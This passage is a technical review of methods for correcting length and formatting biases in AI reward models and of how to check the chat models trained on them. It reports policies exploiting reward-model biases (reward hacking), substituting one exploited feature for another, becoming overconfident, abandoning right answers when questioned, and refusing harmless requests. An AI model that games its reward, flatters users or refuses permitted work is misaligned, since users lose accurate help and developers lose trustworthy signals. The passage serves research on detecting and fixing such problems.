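Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example that this penalty would fix. They asked FsfairX, a public reward model based on Llama 3, to score two answers about why leaves change colour in autumn. The longer one uses bold type and credits an invented "autumn hormone". It scored −3.0312. The shorter one correctly explains that other pigments show as chlorophyll fades, and it scored −3.0468. If the answers have about 600 and 230 characters, the penalised scores are

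wrong answer: −3.0312 − 0.600 = −3.6312

correct answer: −3.0468 − 0.230 = −3.2768

The correct answer now leads by 0.35, but the penalty depends only on the 370 extra characters. If the longer answer had been correct, the same penalty would have put the wrong answer ahead.

One value of α doesn't suit every reward model, because their scores have different scales. Fein and colleagues found that the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers on RewardBench2 was 10.68 points for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and 2.81 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B. An α of 0.001 per character takes 0.6 points off an answer that is 600 characters longer, which is 6% of the first gap and 21% of the second. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) found that this α improved most of the 33 reward models they tested on RewardBench. When they used reward models to rank chat models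 on AlpacaEval, the same α made one reward model's ranking worse and barely changed another's. A given α has a larger effect on AlpacaEval because its answers differ more in length. Under 40% of its pairs differ by less than 600 characters, compared with about 60% on RewardBench.

A developer can instead estimate α from content-fixed pairs. If 400 characters of padding raise the score by 0.2 on average, α should be 0.0005. The test also shows whether a penalty is needed. Several newer reward models already give lower scores to wordy correct answers to maths questions, and a penalty would make that worse. Even a well-chosen penalty can have side effects in training. Lamparth and colleagues found that it made a policy overconfident.

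### A length term in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model whose scores a developer could correct. It treats

β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

as the answer's implicit reward, where π is the policy and π_ref is the starting model. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract α|y| from the reward in the usual reinforcement learning objective and then follow the derivation that leads to DPO. For a winner w and a loser l, the loss becomes

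−log σ( implicit reward of w − implicit reward of l + α(|w| − |l|) )

where σ is the logistic function and lengths are in tokens. When the winner is longer, the length term already explains part of the preference, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. The term does the job of ODIN's length score, with a weight that the developer fixes in advance.

At the start of training, the policy equals the starting model and both implicit rewards are zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With α at 0.01, a pair's weight is 0.27 if the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

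Park and colleagues tested this on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with one dataset of conversations and one of summaries. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones in both (79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the conversations), yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. The length term kept answers much closer to the starting model's length and let the policy move further from that model without producing longer answers. GPT-4 preferred policies trained with the length term to ordinary DPO policies whose answers were of similar length, with win rates close to 20% higher on conversations and 15% higher on summaries. When both kinds of policy used the same β, the length term changed win rates too little to rule out chance.

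With the length term, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training data, but length still explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variation on answers that the policies wrote themselves. A developer therefore has to check the correction on the policy's own answers as well. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces a later method that changes how DPO computes an answer's likelihood, and reports better performance with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

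### Subtracting the average score at each length

A fixed penalty assumes that every extra character earns the same bonus. Huang and colleagues instead assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias as the reward model's average score for answers of similar length, then subtract it.

Suppose answers of around 500 characters average 1.2 points and answers of around 1,500 characters average 2.0. Subtracting these averages lowers a 500-character answer's score from 1.9 to 0.7 and a 1,500-character answer's score from 2.3 to 0.3, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

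The version that worked best fits a smooth curve of score against length. For each answer, it fits a straight line to the answers in the dataset closest to it in length, giving closer ones more weight. It then refits the line with less weight on unusual scores. This needs no human labels, processes 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor, and can work with only a few hundred scores.

The method requires enough answers at every length and a bias that changes gradually with length. Its most doubtful assumption is that true quality doesn't depend on length on average. For cases where quality does, Huang and colleagues multiply the subtracted amount by a constant γ, so a developer can remove only part of the estimated bias.

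Calibration raised RewardBench scores by an average of 2.9 points across the 33 reward models, and the largest drop for any model was about one point. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02, while the fixed penalty reduced it only to 0.21. However, RewardBench favours this kind of correction, because the shorter answer is correct in 60% of its pairs and in 90% of its hard chat questions. Scores were highest at γ = 1.4, which subtracts more than the whole estimated bias. That probably reflects the benchmark's short correct answers, so it isn't a good setting for developers to copy.

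Applying the same procedure to counts of headers, lists and bold text gained 1.9 points. Correcting length and markdown together gained 2.6 points, less than correcting length alone.

Shinoda and colleagues compared the penalty with calibration on FsfairX and on GRM, a reward model based on Gemma 2 2B. The table shows the accuracy of each.

| Reward model | RewardBench, longer answer is right | RewardBench, shorter answer is right | RM-Bench, right answer has the richer style | RM-Bench, wrong answer has the richer style |
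|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| With penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| With calibration | 93.5% | 86.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| GRM | 89.9% | 89.3% | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| With penalty | 88.1% | 91.0% | 84.0% | 51.3% |
| With calibration | 90.6% | 88.4% | 69.5% | 67.0% |

On RewardBench, both corrections raised FsfairX's accuracy by seven or eight points where the shorter answer was right and lowered it by less than two points elsewhere. On RM-Bench, calibration nearly closed the gap between the two columns for GRM. It reversed the gap for FsfairX, so the corrected model favoured plain answers, and its overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

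One possible reason for the overshoot is that the curve pools answers to all prompts. Fein and colleagues had five reward models score 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt. Calibration cut the correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average correlation among answers to the same prompt rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116. The correlation within a prompt matters more for best-of-n sampling, which chooses among answers to one prompt.

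Calibrated scores can also produce better training pairs. Huang and colleagues used FsfairX to label pairs for DPO on Llama 3 8B. Calibration raised the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 41.8% to 51.4% and shortened its answers from 2,404 to 1,867 characters. In a similar experiment by Shinoda and colleagues, calibration raised the length-controlled rate from 37.8% to 43.1% but lowered the raw win rate from 49.7% to 47.1%. Whether calibration helped there depends on whether the developer wants to credit the longer answers.

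### Removing a direction from the representation

A developer who has the reward model's weights can look for the bias inside the network. Fein and colleagues applied the method they used on hedging to length as well. To find the length direction, or linear probe, in the model's internal representation h, they take correct answers to maths questions, average h over the wordy versions and over the concise ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result p to length 1. The model then scores

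h − s(p · h)p

instead of h, where s is the strength and 1 removes the component completely.

This table shows how often each model scored the right answer above a wrong one, before and after full removal of the length direction.

| Reward model | Concise right answer | Wordy right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
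| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |

Removing the direction reduced the first four models' penalty on wordy answers, though the change for the Llama-based Skywork model could be due to chance. Removing DeBERTa's bonus for length showed that it couldn't do the task, since it then did slightly worse than guessing on both kinds of answer.

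On RewardBench2, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, with the largest losses for DeBERTa (2.2 points) and AllenAI-Llama-8B (1.9 points). Fein and colleagues consider a loss of under five points acceptable. That margin is generous, since about five points separate the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

Fein and colleagues also picked the best of 64 answers to each of a set of new maths questions. Average accuracy was 62.1% with the original scores, 62.8% with the length direction removed and 61.2% with calibration. The differences are small, and Lamparth and colleagues later found that such corrections can fail when a policy optimises against them, even if fixed test sets don't show the failure. For the AlpacaEval prompts, Fein and colleagues built a new probe from AlpacaEval answers instead of reusing the maths probe.

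Removing a direction does not work for every bias. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction for agreement with the user, AllenAI-Llama-8B became more likely to accept a user's wrong suggestion on maths questions it could otherwise answer (from 75.6% to 88.7%). On questions it got wrong, its acceptance of a correct suggestion fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. The direction apparently also carries information about which answers are right.

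### Switching off formatting features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. These features often respond to something recognisable, such as the double asterisks that mark bold type. Researchers have published sparse autoencoders for some open language models, and Sun and colleagues reuse these in SteerRM to correct reward models.

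SteerRM runs the markdown and plain versions of its 500 answers through the reward model and records how strongly each autoencoder feature responds. It ranks the features by how much more, and how consistently, they respond to the markdown version, and keeps the top ten. When the model scores a new answer, SteerRM sets those ten features to zero and rebuilds the activations from the rest. The search covers only the first ten layers, because the published autoencoders describe the reward model's later layers poorly. Most formatting features were in layers 1 to 3.

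Across six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, SteerRM raised average accuracy on RM-Bench by 7.3 points where the wrong answer had the richer style. It lowered accuracy by 5.1 points where the right answer had the richer style and by 1.0 point where the styles matched. Overall accuracy rose by about half a point. SteerRM only partly corrected the preference for style. For the Tulu 3 reward model, accuracy where the wrong answer had the richer style rose from 33.9% to 44.2%, still below chance. The richer answers on RM-Bench are also longer than the concise ones, but SteerRM targets only formatting.

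Features found on one reward model don't transfer safely to another. With features from a Skywork model, the Tulu model reached 62.3% accuracy where the wrong answer had the richer style, but dropped from 91.9% to 54.2% where the right answer did. Its overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. Finding features separately for each model takes only a few minutes on four GPUs, and scoring then takes 10% to 15% more computation.

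Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between markdown and plain activations without an autoencoder. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5% for all six models, and they concluded that the autoencoder is necessary. Their test doesn't establish that, because it subtracts the same vector from every answer, including plain ones, and does so inside the network. Fein and colleagues removed only as much of a direction as each answer contained, just before the final score, and lost little accuracy.

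The procedure can be extended to other features. In a small test on 200 maths and code pairs, adding phrases such as "glad to help" to wrong answers lowered a Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Switching off politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

### Holding bias-related neurons constant

Shinoda and colleagues propose CIRM, a correction that works on single neurons, the individual values a network computes. They take 500 examples from RewardBench and correlate each neuron's activation with five properties of the answer: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type. When the model scores answers, they set the most strongly correlated neurons to their median values. Holding each of these neurons at the same value for both answers is meant to estimate a controlled direct effect, with the neurons as the mediator.

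A search over 100 settings determined how many neurons to fix for each property. The result was 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and under 0.1% in FsfairX.

Shinoda and colleagues stress that CIRM avoids the trade-off between biased and unbiased test pairs. On RewardBench, accuracy rose by 0.1 points for both GRM and FsfairX where the shorter answer was right, and rose slightly where the longer one was right. On RM-Bench, where the wrong answer had the richer style, GRM improved from 45.7% to 47.6% and FsfairX fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. Changes this small leave little room for a trade-off. When FsfairX labelled new training pairs, it preferred the longer answer 63.2% of the time without CIRM and 63.4% with it, so CIRM did not reduce its preference for length.

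CIRM had modest effects on training too. When Llama 3 8B was trained with DPO on FsfairX's labels, its AlpacaEval win rate was 49.7% with the original scores and 51.2% with CIRM, or 37.8% and 39.5% after length control. With 805 prompts, chance could explain differences of this size. CIRM did avoid the increase in exclamation marks that came with calibration and the length penalty. When GRM labelled the pairs for Gemma 2, the trained model averaged 0.50 exclamation marks per answer with the original scores, 0.49 with CIRM, 0.62 with calibration and 0.66 with the length penalty.

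### Choosing a correction

A team that can see only a reward model's scores can use a penalty or calibration. The other corrections to a reward model require access to its weights. Using a length term in DPO requires the preference pairs and control over the policy's training.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Features handled | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length penalty | Scores and answer lengths | Almost none, plus tuning for each model | Length | Helps models that favour long answers, but one setting doesn't suit all |
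| Length term in DPO | Preference pairs and the policy's training | About the same as ordinary DPO | Length | Better answers at equal length, on one small model |
| Calibration | A few hundred scored answers or more | Seconds on one processor | Length and countable formatting | Gains on 33 reward models, but it can overshoot and misses bias within a prompt |
| Removing a direction | Weights and a few hundred example pairs | Very little | Length, hedging and answer position, but not agreement with the user | Large gains on maths for three of five models, with small losses elsewhere |
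| SteerRM | Weights, example pairs and a published autoencoder | 10–15% more computation per score | Formatting, and politeness in a small test | Consistent gains on seven models against formatted wrong answers, with losses when the right answer is the formatted one |
| CIRM | Weights and a labelled set for tuning | A search over settings, then very little | Five features at once | Changes within about two points on two models |

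## Checking the chat model trained on a corrected reward

A corrected reward model can pass its bias test and still train a worse chat model. RM-Bench and similar tests use a fixed set of answers. Training moves the policy towards whatever answers the corrected reward model scores highest, and the test may contain few such answers. If extra length no longer earns reward, training can push the policy towards another feature that the reward model overrates, such as confident wording. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution.

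### A length penalty that cost accuracy

To see whether it happens in practice, they trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open chat model, against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest reward models on RM-Bench. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

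with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At λ = 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points. Each setting had four training runs with different random seeds.

The researchers tested the trained policies on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 1,000 from TriviaQA, where the model wrote its own answer and stated the probability that it was right. A third test measured sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear. The user questioned the model's answer, and the researchers counted how often the model changed a right answer to a wrong one.

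| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Right answers abandoned when questioned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

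The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and MMLU accuracy did not change. But with the stronger penalty, the policy got more trivia questions wrong and gave slightly higher confidence figures, which were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The runs without a penalty stayed close to the starting model on all three measures, so the penalty caused these changes.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from the fall in accuracy. The four runs with λ = 8 seem to have differed a good deal, since the 95% interval for their accuracy goes from 29% to 52%. At λ = 4 the changes are mostly in the same direction but could be due to chance.

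The penalty was also strong. At about four characters per token, λ = 8 subtracts 0.02 points per character, 20 times the common setting of 0.001. This reward model's scores may be spread widely enough to justify a larger penalty, but the experiment doesn't show that a mild one is harmful.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that models often hedge and elaborate when unsure, so a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score low. They did not check whether the reward model gave higher scores to the trained policy's more confident answers, which would test this explanation. They also didn't count refusals. The training may have damaged short factual answers in a way that has little to do with confidence.

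Two other studies they cite make substitution more plausible. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) audited the same reward model using rewritten answers of equal length. Of the 17 features they tried, the reward model favoured 10 that a strong LLM judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a length penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Win rates still fell late in training, and the policies had started to refuse harmless requests. They showed the refusals only through examples and did not compare them with those of a policy trained without a penalty.

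A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight chat models to people Reddit users judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. The sycophancy test in the training experiment showed no clear trend, but the starting model already gave in so often that there was little room for an increase.

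### Five possible outcomes

Checking a correction means comparing a chat model trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the uncorrected reward. The comparison shows whether the answers got better or worse and whether any unwanted feature other than the corrected one changed.

| Quality of the answers | Other unwanted features | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Better | No change | Success |
| Better | Some change | Success with a side effect |
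| The same or worse | Some change | Substitution |
| Worse | No change | Overcorrection |
| The same | No change | No effect |

Any change in an unwanted feature other than the one being corrected counts as a side effect, whether up or down. A length correction that also made answers less flattering would therefore count as a success with a side effect, though most developers would welcome the drop in flattery.

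Lamparth and colleagues classify the λ = 8 runs as harmful substitution, which treats accuracy on trivia as the measure of quality and stated confidence as an unwanted feature. Treating confidence as unwanted is debatable, because expressed confidence is partly substance. The chat model is worse under either label, but if a developer counts confidence as relevant, the runs would be classified as overcorrection, since the classification ignores changes in relevant features.

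Overcorrection may happen because the correction is too strong, in which case a weaker one will help. It may also happen because the feature carried useful information, as length does when readers need more explanation, and then changing the strength won't help. A developer can tell which is the cause by applying a quarter, half and three-quarters of the correction and measuring the quality of the answers each time.

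The outcome can also depend on which answers the developer used to estimate the correction. In a simulation, Lamparth and colleagues changed only the average length of those answers. This reversed the sign of the estimated length bias and changed the outcome from success with a side effect to harmful substitution.

### Why fixed test answers can't distinguish them

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. They construct a case in which the same reward model, correction and test answers can lead to any of the four outcomes, depending on the policy's starting point.

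Suppose an answer has three measurable features: length, confidence and correctness. Only correctness matters, but the reward model adds up all three:

score = length + confidence + correctness

The correction removes length from the reward, leaving confidence + correctness. Four starting policies could differ only in how length correlates with confidence and correctness in their own answers. One may ramble when it is wrong, for example, while another writes more when it knows more. An uncorrected reward pulls each policy towards longer answers and whatever accompanies length in its writing, and removing the length bonus removes that pull.

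The table shows the averages for the ideal trained policy when β is 1, in standard deviations above the starting policy. The arrows show the change from the uncorrected reward to the corrected one.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Confidence | Correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Success with a side effect |
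| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 → 1.0 | 1.1 → 1.0 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

The test answers are identical in all four cases, and so are the reward model's scores for them before and after the correction. Any metric computed from these, such as accuracy, win rate or correlation with length, is therefore also identical. Knowing the true quality of every test answer wouldn't help tell the cases apart, nor would adding more answers or features to the test.

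The proof assumes that the policy reaches the theoretical optimum of its training objective, which real training does not. It also uses normally distributed features and a score that is a simple sum. These choices make the arithmetic easier and don't weaken the result, because one example is enough to show that a fixed test can fail. The example doesn't show how often real corrections fail this way.

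The test answers must also come from a source other than the starting policy. If the starting policy wrote them and the developer knows β, the developer can weight each answer by e^(R/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. This estimate is unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the starting policy rarely wrote.

A second theorem states that a developer can tell the outcomes apart using answers from the two trained policies, one for each version of the reward, plus a measure of true quality and a list of unwanted features. This is nearly true by definition, since those quantities define the outcomes, but a developer can use the theorem as a guide to what to collect.

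Ranking tests also miss changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the ranking of the answers stays the same, but the policy trains as if β had doubled and stays closer to its starting point. Best-of-n can't detect this either, because it uses only the order of the scores.

Fixed tests are still informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and the policies' results was 0.75 with best-of-n and 0.61 with PPO. A developer could use such a test to discard poor reward models before training a chat model.

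### A re-test of two corrections

Lamparth and colleagues applied two published length corrections to five reward models, the calibration method of Huang and colleagues and the removal of the length direction by Fein and colleagues. They generated 64 answers to each prompt with Llama 3.2 1B and looked at which one each reward model scored highest before and after correction.

The win rates below compare the corrected model's choices with the original model's on 512 AlpacaEval prompts, after length control, so 50% means no change. The accuracy figures are for 807 school maths questions.

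| Reward model | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed | Maths accuracy, original | Maths accuracy, calibration | Maths accuracy, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
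| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Calibration had almost eliminated the average correlation between score and length across all prompts, but it made the selected answers worse for two of the five models and better for two. Among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, all three Skywork models mildly favoured longer answers before calibration and shorter ones after it. On the maths questions, calibration made the same three models favour longer answers. Removing the direction improved the AlpacaEval choices for four models, but it also caused the largest decline, in AllenAI-Llama-8B.

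Apart from DeBERTa and AllenAI-Llama-8B, the changes are small, and the length-controlled win rate can still shift with answer length. Three of the five researchers also developed the direction-removal method. Like calibration's developers, the researchers ran calibration at its default strength without tuning it for each reward model, but tuning might have helped.

### Thirty published corrections

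Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections, including most of the methods described earlier for changing the data, the training or the finished reward model. None was published with enough evidence to establish success as defined above.

Five of the corrections made the chat model worse in at least one setting, though for two the evidence comes only from the re-test. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their data by length, the resulting policy won 44% of comparisons with the ordinary policy on the RLCD conversations and 57% on the Stack questions. Park and colleagues' length term for DPO cut one win rate on summaries from about 56% to about 45%. They described the drop as statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Either way, each setting had only one training run.

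Another twelve reported a better chat model but did not track enough other features to rule out side effects. ODIN and Crome are in this group, though Crome came closer than most by also measuring answer length and refusals of harmless requests. The remaining thirteen did not measure how the correction itself affected the quality of a chat model's answers. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's expressed confidence.

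The missing evidence doesn't show that the corrections failed, and most of these works appeared before anyone had proposed this standard. Some of the twelve corrections may well be clean successes.

### Later evidence

The length-penalty experiment doesn't seem to have a direct replication yet, but three later papers are relevant to it. The closest is *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). Its researchers listed the behaviours that a policy had exploited, then retrained the reward model on pairs that ranked a good answer with none of these behaviours above an answer with at least one. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on the test set, but a policy trained against it still exploited it, mostly through different behaviours. Bias substitution would predict this result, which the paper uses to argue for its own method of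 finding and penalising such behaviours during training.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows that correcting a reward for length can replace one length bias with the opposite one. The paper started with a score that favoured short answers and used it as the reward at four strengths of length correction. With no correction, the policy's answers became 35.2% shorter. With full correction, the policy padded its answers, which became 33.6% longer. The two strengths in between changed length by −4.2% and +12.8%.

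A policy doesn't always learn to exploit a bias in its scorer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave an LLM judge one of four biases and trained policies on two datasets. The policies exploited a preference for certain words and one for self-praise on both datasets. They did not exploit a preference for a certain tone on one dataset or for a certain format on the other. Some of the policies that had exploited a bias scored almost as well as before on general benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, so a developer who ran only those benchmarks could have missed the problem.

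### A checklist

A developer can run most of these checks on a small scale. Lamparth and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single rented GPU or through commercial interfaces.

1. Optimise a policy against both the original and the corrected reward model, using best-of-n or a short training run, and compare the two policies with each other. A comparison with the starting model alone doesn't isolate the effect of the correction.
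2. Repeat this from at least two starting policies from different model families, and report each result separately. In the proof, the starting policy alone determined the outcome.
3. Use several random seeds. Four were too few to settle whether the milder length penalty did any harm.
4. Measure correctness directly, on questions that the model answers in its own words. Multiple-choice accuracy hid the damage in the length-penalty experiment. The grader should compare answers with a reference and should not share the reward model's instructions, or it may share its biases.
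5. Track length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained policy's own answers. For confidence, ask for a probability with each answer and compute both its average and its AUC. For sycophancy, question the model's right answers and count how many it abandons. Formatting, hedging and refusals are also worth counting.
6. Report the standard deviation of the reward scores on the same answers before and after the correction. If it changed, adjust β or rescale the scores before blaming or crediting the correction.
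7. If the policy got worse, try weaker versions of the correction.
8. Estimate the correction again from a second set of answers, such as one that people labelled instead of an LLM judge, and see whether the outcome is the same.

Passing these checks on a small model is only moderate evidence about a large one. The policies here had 1 or 3 billion parameters, and the training experiment used one reward model and one set of prompts. A stronger chat model might keep its factual accuracy under a length penalty, or it might learn subtler ways to raise its score.

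The checks also cover only the features on the developer's list, and they compare averages. If a policy became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones, its average confidence might not change, which is one reason to compute the AUC as well. A developer can run an automated search like the one by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy to find biases toward unlisted features in the corrected reward model's scores, but still has to check whether the trained policy exploits them.
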